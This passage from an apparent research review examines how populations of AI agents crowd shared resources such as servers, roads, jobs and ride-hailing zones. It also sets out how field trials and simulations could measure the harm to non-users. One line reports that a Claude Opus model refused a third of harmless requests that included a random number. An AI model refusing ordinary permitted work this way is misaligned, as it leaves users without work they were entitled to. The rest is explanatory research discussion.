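The two servers could have finished eight of the nine jobs, for instance if seven agents had chosen A and two had chosen B. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents and all 24 of GPT-6.1 Sol agents, every agent chose A, so A finished six jobs and B finished none. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna agents did almost exactly the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents sent most of their jobs to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88 on average.

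Again, this is not an equilibrium. With all nine agents at server A, each had a 67% chance of finishing its job, but any one of them would have been certain to finish by moving to server B.

The shared record helped some models. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 2.12 jobs without it and 6.00 with it. The record made little difference to how many jobs Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna finished, because many of their agents were already trying server A and the record led the rest to try it too.

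Ezaki and colleagues then told the agents that nine of them were still competing. The agents built on Claude Haiku all chose server A anyway. Those built on GPT-6 Luna chose it more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another, so the average effect was zero. An agent can't work out which server to choose just from knowing that nine agents are competing for eight places.

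Crowding is harmless if the popular option has enough room. When only six jobs were left, or when the agents had a second round to try again, Claude Haiku's agents still all chose server A but finished every job that could be finished.

### Giving each agent its own random number

The agents need something that differs between them. The researchers added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.38, and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. Sol's agents seem to have applied a threshold to the number. In a separate test, they never chose server B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher.

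A further test showed that it mattered whether the agents' numbers differed, not just whether each agent had one. The researchers gave the nine agents in each group either one shared number or nine different ones, using the same 24 numbers in both conditions.

| Average jobs finished, out of 8 possible | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 |
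| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Across all the groups, Sol's agents chose server A 160 times with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have shown almost no change in behaviour, even though the groups with different numbers finished two more jobs on average.

The remedy didn't work for every model. Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna almost always chose server A whatever their number, and Claude Opus refused a third of the requests that included a number. An explicit rule was more reliable with some models. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose server B and all others to choose A, Sol and Claude Haiku followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. Luna did not improve with this rule. An earlier version, which left the other agents free to choose, had reduced Luna's average from 6.25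 jobs to 5.25 because too many of those agents also chose B.

Agents that choose servers using independent random numbers can't guarantee all eight jobs, because the number of agents on each server varies by chance. If every agent chooses server A with the same probability, the average is highest, at 7.40 jobs, when that probability is about 0.74.

Users would also have a reason to break that rule. If the other eight agents follow it, an agent that always goes to server A finishes its job about 86% of the time, compared with 82% for one that follows the rule. If every agent instead chooses server A with probability 0.81, both servers offer the same chance of finishing, so no agent gains by deviating. This equilibrium still finishes 7.29 jobs on average. Self-interested agents could therefore recover most of the lost capacity by choosing randomly and independently. Finishing all eight jobs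 every time would require a coordinator that assigns jobs to servers.

Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, is a less dependable way to get this result. It reduced agreement in Ballestero and colleagues' naming game, but when the goal was to differ, the models still matched one another more often than people did, even at extreme settings. On the two roads, raising GPT-5.4 mini's temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 cut the warned agents' average only from 94 minutes to 91.5. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, added randomness will rarely change the choice. Software outside the model can instead draw the random number and make the final choice with the right probability.

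### The bar problem

Sometimes each agent must choose whether to use a single resource or stay away. The economist Brian Arthur described this situation in 1994 with the example of El Farol, a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. A forecast that everyone believes and acts on will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet evening and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

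In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents play this game. An agent wins a point if it goes and the bar is within its capacity, or if it stays at home and the bar is overcrowded. Otherwise it loses a point. With four agents and room for two, agents deciding by coin toss would overcrowd the bar in 31.25% of rounds. Small models such as GPT-3.5 overcrowded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5%.

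Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make overcrowding worse, but they acknowledge that their comparison is weak. The runs also differed in the agents' prompted personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. Personality alone could have a large effect. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overcrowded the bar in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

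They also explain why similar reasoning is dangerous. Suppose each of N agents goes with probability q, and the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the number who go is then

Nq(1 − q)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part in brackets is the effect of similarity. A correlation of 0.01 raises the variance by 3% with four agents, but makes it 11 times as large with 1,000. So a similarity too slight to notice in a small test could cause large swings in a city.

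### When capacity is scarce

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studies how the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on C/N, the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them. Most of the populations run on language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough that they might fit inside a car or a medical device. Each model is given the number of agents that used the resource in recent rounds and predicts the next number. The agent then tends either to act on the prediction or to do the opposite.

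Johnson compared five populations of agents. One chose by independent coin tosses, and another consisted of identical agents that learned. The other three each mixed different models. Of these, one didn't learn, one learned, and one both learned and formed groups. When the capacity ratio was below about 0.5, the coin-tossing agents overloaded the resource least often and the identical learners most often. Above that ratio, the mixed populations that learned did best, with or without groups, and overloads became rare. Populations of 11 and 15 agents had a similar crossover.

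The crossover occurs near one half because the agents tend to split into two opposing camps, and when one camp uses the resource, the other tends to stay away. Seven agents usually formed two camps of three, with one agent on its own. A camp of three fits when the resource can serve four agents, but overloads it when it can serve only two.

Johnson also reports that some individual agents did very well while the system was failing. When the resource had room for only one agent, the group-forming population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that acted on their predictions won 84% of the time. But the scoring counts staying away from an overloaded resource as a win. Since the resource was within its capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, most of those wins must have gone to agents that correctly predicted an overload and went without the resource.

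### Whether diversity helps

Based on these results, Johnson recommends that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations (a capacity ratio of 0.29) all run the same cheap software. This seems to contradict the road experiment, in which identical agents caused the jam.

The two results are compatible because the agents in Johnson's best population under scarcity choose independently of one another. Johnson labels them "identical LLMs", but according to the paper's methods, each agent follows the same rule of using the resource with probability C/N and makes its own random draw, without reading a message or reacting to history. The 50 drivers also followed the same rule, but theirs responded to a message they had all received, so they made the same choice. Johnson's identical agents that learned from a shared history are a closer match to the drivers, and they were the worst of the five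 populations.

The charging advice is therefore sound only if the software makes independent random choices with the right probability. Each car would then try to charge with probability 2/7, and more than two would turn up about 32% of the time. If the software instead reacted to a shared status page, all seven cars might arrive whenever a station became free.

The comparison also unfairly favors the coin tosses, because their probability is set using both the capacity and the number of agents, and Johnson's other agents have neither number. The experiment can't show how well different models would do with that information.

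Using models from several companies reduces crowding only if those models respond differently. In the naming game, it cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 9%. It might help much less on the two roads. After the warning, about 4% of GPT-5.4 mini's agents and 13% of Claude Haiku's and Gemini's chose the emptier road. If each model's agents kept choosing at these rates, 90% of drivers in an equal mix of the three would take the crowded road, and journeys would still average at least 86 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues have not yet tested such mixed populations.

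### Limits of small games

These experiments show that copies of a model can all crowd one option against their own interests, but not how often this will happen on real roads or servers. The games have one or two options, a fixed number of players and quick, clear feedback. A real driver can leave earlier, take a train or overrule her agent. A company that guides many drivers can count how many it has already sent down a road, which the agents in these games could not do.

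The experimenters' design also produced some of the behaviour. The road prompts told agents to think about other drivers, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another. Johnson added the learning and the group formation with separate code, so it is unknown whether language models would form such groups on their own.

Small changes in how information is presented to agents can reverse a result. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports experiments in which agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. Every population of GPT agents ended up moving together when the agents read a numerical summary of the positions, but none did when they read a histogram. Populations of Claude agents did the reverse when the links between agents were stronger. The format of each agent's history also affected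 how many agents took the shortcut in the Braess-network experiments with GPT-4o.

The same prompt can give different results at different times. In the server experiments, agents that hadn't seen the record of server A's recovery chose server A 27% of the time in one batch of GPT-6 Luna runs and 52% in another, with the same instructions and report layout. The researchers collected all their data within two weeks in October 2026, so one batch may be a poor guide to what the same agents will do even a few days later.

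## Field experiments that measure effects on non-users

Games with 50 agents can show how crowding starts, but not how much it harms jobseekers. Economists have measured that harm in trials of programmes that help some jobseekers compete for vacancies others also want. An AI agent that writes applications would help its users in much the same way, so these trials show how researchers could test one in the field.

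### Why the control group misleads

The lottery for 100 places showed how an ordinary randomised trial can find a gain when the population as a whole gains nothing, because people who use the agent take places from the control group. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) point out in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* that a programme could look successful in such a trial even if its only effect was to harm the control group.

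Giving the agent to only a few people protects the control group, but the trial then estimates only D(0), the gain of the first users. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) illustrates the problem with an example from the economist James Heckman and colleagues. A government offers a small number of school leavers a grant to attend college, and many more of them enrol than in the control group. If it offered the grant to every school leaver, there would be many more graduates, the extra pay that graduates earn would fall, and fewer people would enrol than the trial suggested. In one setting that Heckman and colleagues discuss, ignoring this response makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

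### Randomising the share as well as the person

In a saturation design, researchers divide the population into areas that barely compete with one another and randomly assign each area an adoption share. They then randomly choose that share of people in each area to receive the agent. According to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026), researchers have used such designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers, job placement and loans.

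The same lottery illustrates what field experiments could show about an agent. Suppose there are many towns, each with 1,000 applicants for 100 places, and the agent again doubles an applicant's weight. If a share p of applicants use the agent, the total weight in a town is 1,000(1 + p), so a user's chance of a place is 20/(1 + p)% and a non-user's is 10/(1 + p)%.

| Share with an agent | Users' chance | Non-users' chance | Average chance | Direct effect, D(p) | Effect on non-users |
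|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | 10% | – | – |
| 25% | 16% | 8% | 10% | +8 points | −2 points |
| 50% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 10% | +6.7 points | −3.3 points |
| 75% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 10% | +5.7 points | −4.3 points |
| 100% | 10% | – | 10% | – | – |

An ordinary trial covers a single row, so it can yield only the direct effect, the difference between users and non-users in the same town. The effect on non-users comes from comparing them with people in the towns at 0%. For the total effect, T(p), researchers compare everyone in a town, users and non-users together, with everyone in the towns at 0%. It is zero at every share. (In *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026), "total effect" means a comparison of users alone with people at another share. The two definitions agree when everyone in one set of towns is a user and nobody in the other set is.)

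The towns at 0% are easy to leave out, but the experiment needs them. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) works through a simpler design in which half the areas treat one-third of people and the other half treat two-thirds. In the lottery, raising the share from one-third to two-thirds would lower users' chances from 15% to 12% and non-users' from 7.5% to 6%. The researchers would learn that wider use brings no further gain, but not whether the first third of users had left the town better or worse off.

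A saturation design needs areas that are separate. If applicants from a town at 100% saturation also apply in a town at 0%, they lower the chances of the people there, and the trial understates the harm.

Randomising whole towns also loses precision. People in one town share an economy, so their outcomes tend to move together, and 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 people scattered across the country. If the outcomes of any two people in a town have a correlation of ρ, then m people there provide as much information as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent people. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, that is only 91 people. If about 10% of people succeed, a trial comparing 50 such towns at 100% treatment with 50 at 0% would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.8 percentage points. Randomising the same 100,000 people individually would reduce that to about 0.5 points, but only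 for the direct effect. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides sample-size formulas for these trials and analyses how much precision researchers may lose if there turns out to be no interference.

### Job-search help in France

Crépon and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind. From 2007, the French government paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. Each jobseeker was supposed to meet a dedicated caseworker every week. The researchers sorted 235 local areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly chose which area would offer the programme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible jobseekers.

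The main results cover 11,806 people who were not in work at the start and answered a survey eight months later. In areas with the programme, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people who weren't. But those who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than jobseekers in areas where nobody was offered it. Compared with those same jobseekers, people offered help gained about 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for the 2.1-point loss is fairly weak, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

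Only about a third of the people offered help took it up, so the researchers also estimated the effect per 1,000 participants. In an ordinary trial, the estimate would have been 57 additional long-term jobs. Compared with jobseekers in areas where no one was offered help, participants gained only 36, because the other 21 reflected losses in the control group. For every 1,000 participants there were also about 2,300 eligible non-participants in the same areas, and 48 of them missed out on a job. The net estimate is therefore a loss of 12 jobs. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative figure too seriously, because the margin of error easily includes zero, but they could not rule out that the programme had no net benefit. After 12 months, the people offered help no longer had an advantage either.

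The losses depended on the state of the labour market. Competition for jobs was strongest in areas of high unemployment during the 2008 recession. There, jobseekers who weren't offered help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in areas without the programme, according to *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Elsewhere, Crépon and colleagues found no significant loss. They reason that employers who are hiring freely can take on better-prepared applicants without turning others away, but when there are few openings, better preparation mostly changes who gets them. The losses were also concentrated among men, and the researchers have no solid explanation for this.

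The trial could not show whether the harm grew with the share of eligible graduates offered help. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, and about 35% of those offered help accepted it, so even in areas where every eligible graduate was offered help, only about 7% of young jobseekers took part. A far larger share of jobseekers might use an application-writing agent that anyone could download.

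### Later trials in Sweden and Denmark

*Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment in Sweden in 2015. At 36 of 72 employment offices, chosen at random, caseworkers held extra meetings with about half of the newly unemployed. The rate at which people left unemployment rose by 4.6% for those with extra meetings and fell by 3.8% for others at the same offices. The researchers found no sign that caseworkers had neglected the second group, so the losses seem to have come from competition for jobs. As in France, the losses were larger where jobs were scarce.

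The researchers then used their results in a labour-market model to estimate the effect of giving every new jobseeker the extra meetings. In the model, unemployment fell by about 0.2 percentage points, partly because employers posted more vacancies. In the version published six years later, Cheung and colleagues (2025) stress that the programme's overall value depends on how the losses to non-users affect the labour market and how firms react. A programme can therefore be worth expanding even if it harms non-users.

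Gautier, Muller and colleagues (2018) came to a harsher conclusion about a Danish programme in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*. They found that non-participants in the trial regions took longer to find jobs after the programme began. Their model predicts that a large roll-out would reduce welfare, although a standard cost-benefit analysis favoured the programme. However, the trial took place in only two regions, which were not chosen at random, so the comparison with other regions is weaker than in France or Sweden. Crépon and colleagues cite two studies that found little or no displacement, a British study of help for young unemployed people and a study of an online marketplace that gave workers short jobs.

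The trial closest to a test of an AI agent gave all of its help through a website. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on one day in March 2019. Some saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had listed, some saw suggestions for related occupations, and some saw both. An algorithm generated the suggestions from the job changes of earlier jobseekers. Nobody received advice in ten of the country's 98 municipalities, while about 60% of jobseekers received it in 44 and about 90% in the other 44.

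The effect of advice varied with the share of local jobseekers who received it. Where fewer than half did, either kind by itself raised earnings and working hours by 8.5 to 9.5%. Where more than three-quarters did, people with advice did about as well as the control group. An ordinary comparison of people with and without advice, which ignores this share, found that those who saw vacancy numbers had earned only 1.9% more than the control group after a year, and that the other two versions had no significant effect on earnings.

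The harm fell on jobseekers who received the advice, unlike in France, where it fell on those without help. Jobseekers without advice did slightly better, if anything, as more of their neighbours received it. Jobseekers with similar profiles saw similar advice, so they crowded into the same occupations and left fewer people competing for others, much as copies of a language model crowd onto the same road. Altmann and colleagues found the problem by comparing users across municipalities where different shares of jobseekers received advice, and would have missed it if they had compared only non-users.

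The figure for low shares has a weakness. Because many people look for work outside their own municipality, the researchers calculated each share over a municipality and its neighbours. Nobody who received advice lived in a municipality with a share much below 60%, so the results for shares below 50% depend on municipalities that border one of the ten without advice. The researchers did check that people's earnings in the year before the trial were unrelated to the shares their municipalities later received.

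### Clusters, switchbacks and small price changes

Online companies face the same problem when they test a new feature. If Airbnb raises the fee on half of its listings and ten guests move to the other half, the two groups end up 20 bookings apart even though the total hasn't changed. To avoid this, a company can group listings that compete mainly with each other into clusters, then change the fee for every listing in some clusters and leave the other clusters unchanged.

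*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) compares randomising single listings with randomising clusters of listings on Airbnb. A trial of fees confirmed that randomising single listings gives a biased estimate and that clustering reduces the bias. A second trial tested an algorithm that suggests prices to hosts. The best estimate was that 54% of the effect found by randomising single listings was bias, but this was not statistically significant because the trial was too small to detect anything but extreme bias.

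Some bias remains if guests compare listings from different clusters. Larger clusters reduce this bias but leave fewer units to randomise. As Wager and Xu point out, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country. A trial that gives the feature to whole clusters also measures only the total effect. To see who gains and who loses, the company would have to leave some people in each cluster without the feature.

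When a market can't be divided by place, a company can sometimes run a switchback experiment, in which it turns a feature on for the whole market in some periods and off in others, then compares the two. Google's trial in ten cities used this design, giving drivers different route advice on different days. Each day provides only one observation per city, however many people drive, so half a year provides about 180 per city.

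The method works if the effects appear and fade within a period. A traffic jam usually clears overnight, but a court's backlog remains the next morning, so the days without the feature would look almost as bad as the days with it. Longer periods reduce this bias but leave fewer periods to compare. The method would not work for job-search help, because the gains in France took months to appear and more months to fade. Daily switching, like Google's trial, also leaves little time for induced demand to appear.

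Wager and Xu propose a method that keeps every individual in the sample. Suppose a ride-hailing company wants to know what would happen if it paid all its drivers more. It raises or lowers each driver's pay by a tiny random amount. Doubling the pay of half the drivers would lead them to work longer and leave fewer passengers for the rest, but these tiny changes hardly alter the total supply of drivers, so drivers barely affect one another. By comparing drivers, the company can measure how strongly they respond to pay. It then uses a model of the market to predict how thinly passengers would be spread if everyone received the raise and more drivers turned out. When the market is large, this method is far more precise than changing everyone's pay from day to day.

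Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, extend the idea to products or programmes whose side effects work through prices. Suppose 1,000 families each rent a holiday flat for about a week. An ordinary trial finds that an agent is worth £30 to a family and leads it to book an extra 0.1 weeks on average. If every family had one, they would want 100 more weeks than before. Small random fees for families and owners reveal that each £1 on the price closes five weeks of that gap, because families book less and owners offer more. The price would therefore rise by £20:

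effect through the price = −£1 per £1 of price × (100 ÷ 5) = −£20

Each family's gain falls from £30 to £10. The other £20 goes to the owners, so whether it counts as a loss depends on whose welfare the evaluator is measuring.

This method loses little statistical power, but it relies on assumptions about the market. Adding the two effects gives an approximation that is most reliable for small changes, and a queue close to its limit does not respond in proportion to changes in demand. More seriously, the method requires that one person's agent affects others only through prices. If employers stop trusting cover letters because everyone's agent writes good ones, the loss does not appear in any price, so the estimate would omit it.

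In markets that follow a written rule, such as auctions or school admissions, researchers can use the rule to estimate side effects. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, does this by rerunning a modified version of the allocation procedure on data from a single market. In the lottery, once a trial on a few applicants shows that an agent doubles an applicant's weight, anyone who knows the rule can calculate that each applicant's chance would return to 10% if everyone used one. But employers don't choose staff by a published formula, so this approach would not work for most hiring.

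### Trials of AI tools so far

No field trial appears to have randomised the share of people who use an AI tool yet. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys experiments on AI and learning from 2023 to 2026, all of which compare students who had AI with students who didn't. This limitation may matter little for learning itself, since one student's understanding doesn't reduce another's, but it would matter for an exam that awards a fixed number of places.

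*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports trials of seven AI applications in online retail. The researchers recognise that treated customers could affect others, for example by changing which products appear in search results. They estimate that only a small fraction of the platform's users were treated. This makes contamination of the control group less likely, but it also means that the trials estimate something close to D(0).

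*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a 2025 report on a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, comes a little closer to measuring effects on non-users. It records the share of each worker's colleagues who had a licence and uses it to help predict how often people used the tool. But that share depended on how firms had distributed their licences, and the analysis predicted use rather than measuring what happened to colleagues without a licence. The road game did vary the share of AI agents, putting 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents in groups of 20 drivers, but only in a laboratory.

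### Releasing an agent region by region

Companies often release products in a few countries at a time. If a developer randomized the order, it could compare regions that already had its agent with regions still waiting for it. It would be better to copy the French design by grouping similar regions and randomly assigning each a different maximum share of people who can use the agent. The regions should match the resource that people compete for, such as a commuting area for jobs or a road network for driving. Some regions would have to go without the agent long enough to reveal slow effects. In France, a comparison that ended after eight months would have missed that the gains were temporary.

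A developer would struggle to do this alone, because it knows only what happened to its own users and can't stop people in the waiting regions from using a rival's agent. Crépon and colleagues had a similar problem in July 2008, when the French ministry offered counselling firms a more profitable contract for another programme. The firms almost stopped running the programme being tested and began enrolling people from the trial's control group in the new one, so the researchers left the last groups of jobseekers out of their analysis.

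A job platform is better placed, because it has records of every applicant and employer on its site and can limit how many applicants use an agent there. It would still miss jobs that people find elsewhere. A public agency may have the best data. The Danish study could follow everyone's earnings through official registers, whether or not they had received advice. An agency could also randomise which of its local offices accept forms submitted by agents, then compare waiting times for all applicants. In each case, the evaluator should also record how much work the extra messages create for employers or officials.

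Even a well-designed release reveals harm only after many people in some region have started to use the agent. In the network of 4,000 drivers, the shortcut lengthened the average journey only once more than a quarter of drivers knew about it. A developer who released the agent to 5% of drivers everywhere, then 10%, then 20%, would find nothing wrong at any stage. The Danish advice also looked most successful when only a small share of people received it. To measure the total effect of universal use without a simulation, the developer has to bring some regions close to full adoption while keeping others at zero. This confines any harm to a few regions, but it can affect people there who don't use the agent and never agreed to take part.

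Withdrawing the agent may not undo the harm quickly. If agents raised demand from 80 to 110 requests a day at the office that can handle 100, it would build up a backlog of 1,250 requests in half a year, or 125 working days. After the developer withdrew the agent and demand returned to 80 a day, the office would need 62 or 63 working days, about three months, to clear the backlog.

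## Simulated tests of whole agent populations before release

In a simulation, a developer can test full adoption from the start, whereas a field trial at that scale could harm a whole region. Simulation suits AI agents well because an evaluator can run the same software that makes many of the decisions when everyone uses an agent. An economist simulating a labour market has to guess how people decide.

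In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated a ride-hailing company whose drivers let a language model make their decisions. Whether the agent helped drivers as a group depended on a company policy that the agent's developer would not control.

### Five hundred drivers in Manhattan

A ride-hailing company often has idle drivers in one district and unanswered requests in another, so it pays some drivers to move. Wang and Fielbaum compared two policies for choosing which drivers to move and where. Under the reactive policy, the company counts the requests it has just lost in each of 29 zones and sends one idle driver for each lost request, keeping travel to a minimum. Under the anticipatory policy, it forecasts requests for the next half-hour and pays for a move only if it expects to earn more in commission than the move costs.

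The simulated city had 500 drivers and 52,461 ride requests, sampled from New York taxi records for a Wednesday in March 2016. Some drivers used an agent built on Jev, an inexpensive language model, with instructions to maximise the driver's own net income. The agent read a description of the driver's position and recent earnings, and of the fares and idle drivers in each zone. It then chose to accept a ride, accept a paid move, stay put or drive to another zone unpaid. The other drivers did whatever the company asked and never moved on their own.

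The researchers simulated the city with 0, 100, 250 and 500 AI drivers. In half of the runs with AI drivers, the agents also read a plain-language explanation of the company's rules. A European Union directive that member states must put into law by December 2026 will require companies to provide such an explanation.

The table shows how much more drivers earned per day than when all 500 obeyed the company, in runs where agents knew the rules. With 100 AI drivers, each gained $87–90 a day under the anticipatory policy and $7–21 under the reactive one. With 500, those gains shrank to $51–56 and no more than $3, respectively.

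| AI drivers | Reactive policy: AI drivers | Other drivers | All drivers | Anticipatory policy: AI drivers | Other drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +7.1 | −2.7 | −0.8 | +90.4 | +2.7 | +20.3 |
| 250 | +5.9 | −6.5 | −0.3 | +72.9 | +2.2 | +37.5 |
| 500 | about 0 | – | about 0 | +56 | – | +56 |

Under the reactive policy, the AI drivers gained at the other drivers' expense. At 50% adoption, the direct effect, D(p), was about $12 a day, but the total effect on drivers, T(p), was slightly below zero. Under the anticipatory policy, neither group lost, and the total effect grew with adoption even as each user's gain shrank. An early trial would have shown that the agent helps its users under both policies, but it would have overstated the benefit of universal use under one and shown a benefit that doesn't last under the other.

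The difference comes from how many trips the fleet gains when an AI driver moves to another zone without being paid to. Under the anticipatory policy, each such move added an average of 0.82 to 1.40 trips to the fleet's total, so the AI drivers' extra fares came mostly from passengers the company would otherwise have lost. Under the reactive policy, each move added an average of only 0.13 to 0.27 trips. The company was already paying many drivers to go where it had lost requests, so an AI driver who went there was more likely to take a fare from another driver in the fleet.

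The large gain under the anticipatory policy also reflects a poor starting point, since the agent mainly made up for a weakness in the company's own planning. Obedient drivers earned $520 a day under this policy and $592 under the reactive one, because the company made fewer offers and left more drivers waiting in quiet zones. Even when all 500 drivers used the agent and knew the rules, they earned 2.6% less under the anticipatory policy than under the reactive one.

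### What a population test should include

The evaluator chooses something that the agent's users will compete for, such as passengers, appointments or space on a server, and models how much of it there is and how people get it. A test without a limited supply can't show congestion. A model that is too simple can also give the wrong answer. Besides Manhattan, Wang and Fielbaum simulated a small city with three zones and ten drivers. Under the anticipatory policy with disclosed rules, drivers using Jev earned 11% more than obedient drivers in Manhattan but 3% less in the small city. The company's forecast in the small city exactly matched the true average demand, so the company already placed drivers well, and their own moves tended to take them away from where they were needed.

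The next step is to run the simulation at adoption shares from 0 to 100%. Testing only low shares will miss harm that appears at higher ones, as it does in the network of 4,000 drivers. Testing only 0 and 100% would miss a peak in between, like those in the simulations of Rome. Steps of ten percentage points would reveal both patterns, but the evaluator needs smaller steps where a queue is close to its limit.

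Evaluators should also vary the capacity ratio, which, as Johnson points out, developers can know before they release an agent. Otherwise they may apply a result from a busy day to a quiet one, or the reverse. The ride-hailing study did not vary this ratio. It had about 105 requests per driver, and an obedient driver served only 54 to 61, so anyone who drove to the right place could find spare passengers. With half as many requests, an AI driver would probably have taken more of her extra fares from other drivers, even under the anticipatory policy.

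The simulation also has to let demand rise when an agent makes a task easier, an effect called induced demand. If demand is fixed, a test of a form-filling agent would show no change in waiting times however many people used it, even for an office that extra requests would overwhelm. Evaluators seldom know in advance how much demand will rise, so they should try several sizes of increase and report where the result changes.

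Wang and Fielbaum fixed every ride request in advance and kept all 500 drivers at work all day. In a real city, an extra $56 a day might attract more drivers, who would share the same passengers. More reliable service might also attract more passengers. A one-day simulation can't show either response, or what drivers learn over several weeks. An evaluator who expects slow changes needs longer runs and agents that remember earlier days.

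The test also varies the messages agents receive and the models they run on. On the two-road network, one added sentence lengthened the average journey by half an hour, so a developer who tests only one prompt may mistake its effect for a fixed property of the agent. Researchers also have to run mixed populations, because they can't reliably predict the result by averaging those from uniform ones. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to 12 of 50 agents, traffic was about three times as unbalanced as they had predicted from groups in which every agent read the same message.

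In the three-zone city, Wang and Fielbaum compared Jev with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small reasoning model from Anthropic. Both models answered all 12 questions about each policy's rules correctly, so they would have scored the same on a per-agent test of comprehension. But under the reactive policy, disclosing the rules cut the company's profit by 15% when the drivers used Jev and raised it by 48% when they used Haiku. Haiku's drivers moved around much more on their own. Disclosure made both fleets move less, which brought Haiku's fleet closer to the most profitable amount of movement and took Jev's below it.

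Agents can also act alike without doing harm. In Manhattan, agents that knew the rules moved in step about twice as much at eight in the evening as agents that didn't. Yet the fleet that moved in step most, under the anticipatory policy with disclosed rules, also brought the company its highest profit. Similarity scores are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what happens to people. A better check is to compare the agents with a population that chooses at random, such as Mori and Johnson's, in which each agent tries to use the resource with probability C/N. If real agents overload it more often than these do, the cause is how they choose as well as the shortage.

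Some participants should be people, or a model of people that researchers have checked against real behaviour. If the evaluator leaves out everyone without an agent, the test can't show whether non-users are harmed or how they might relieve the congestion.

Finally, the evaluator should report results separately for users, non-users, the whole population and the organisation that runs the resource. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation, the company's profit rose with the number of AI drivers under both policies. With 250 AI drivers under the reactive policy and disclosed rules, the company earned about $4,200 a day more than with an obedient fleet, while each driver without an agent lost $6.50. A combined total for the drivers and the company would have been positive and hidden that loss. Much of the company's gain came from payments it avoided when AI drivers turned down its offers.

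### What developers test now

AI companies publish system cards, which report the tests they run before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including hacking, dangerous biology, alignment and model welfare. None of its headings describes a test in which many users' agents compete for a limited resource.

The card's "Multi-Agent" section covers only agents that work as teammates. In some tests, five copies of the model rebuild one computer program together, and in others, a lead agent recruits helpers. The team of five reached a given score about twice as fast as a single agent. Anthropic calculated the times from standard processing speeds so that queues on its servers would not affect the comparison. This is a fair way to compare teams, but it excludes the kind of delay that a congestion test would measure.

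Anthropic released the next version in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking, safeguards and agents' resistance to manipulation follow the same order as before.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI measured how the model behaved in each task, not whether the agents got in one another's way. Another section covers tests for unintended communication between agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contributed evaluations of Astra's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

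In late September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents "built to handle everything". Agents like these may well compete for the same restaurant tables and appointments. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, assesses dangerous capabilities in three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself), none of which covers congestion.

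Google describes its TRUST framework as a blueprint for governing agents that considers how they interact with users and "the digital ecosystem". Those interactions could include congestion, but the framework is a policy approach, not a test. Google has measured the population-wide effects of route advice in its ten-city trial, but only long after people had started using Google Maps.

The companies may run population tests that they don't publish. Their system cards concentrate on misuse and on models that act against their instructions, but an agent following harmless instructions may still cause congestion. A population test would give competing users their own agents, raise the share of people using agents in steps, and record what happens to everyone else. Wang and Fielbaum, two academics in Sydney, ran much of this test.

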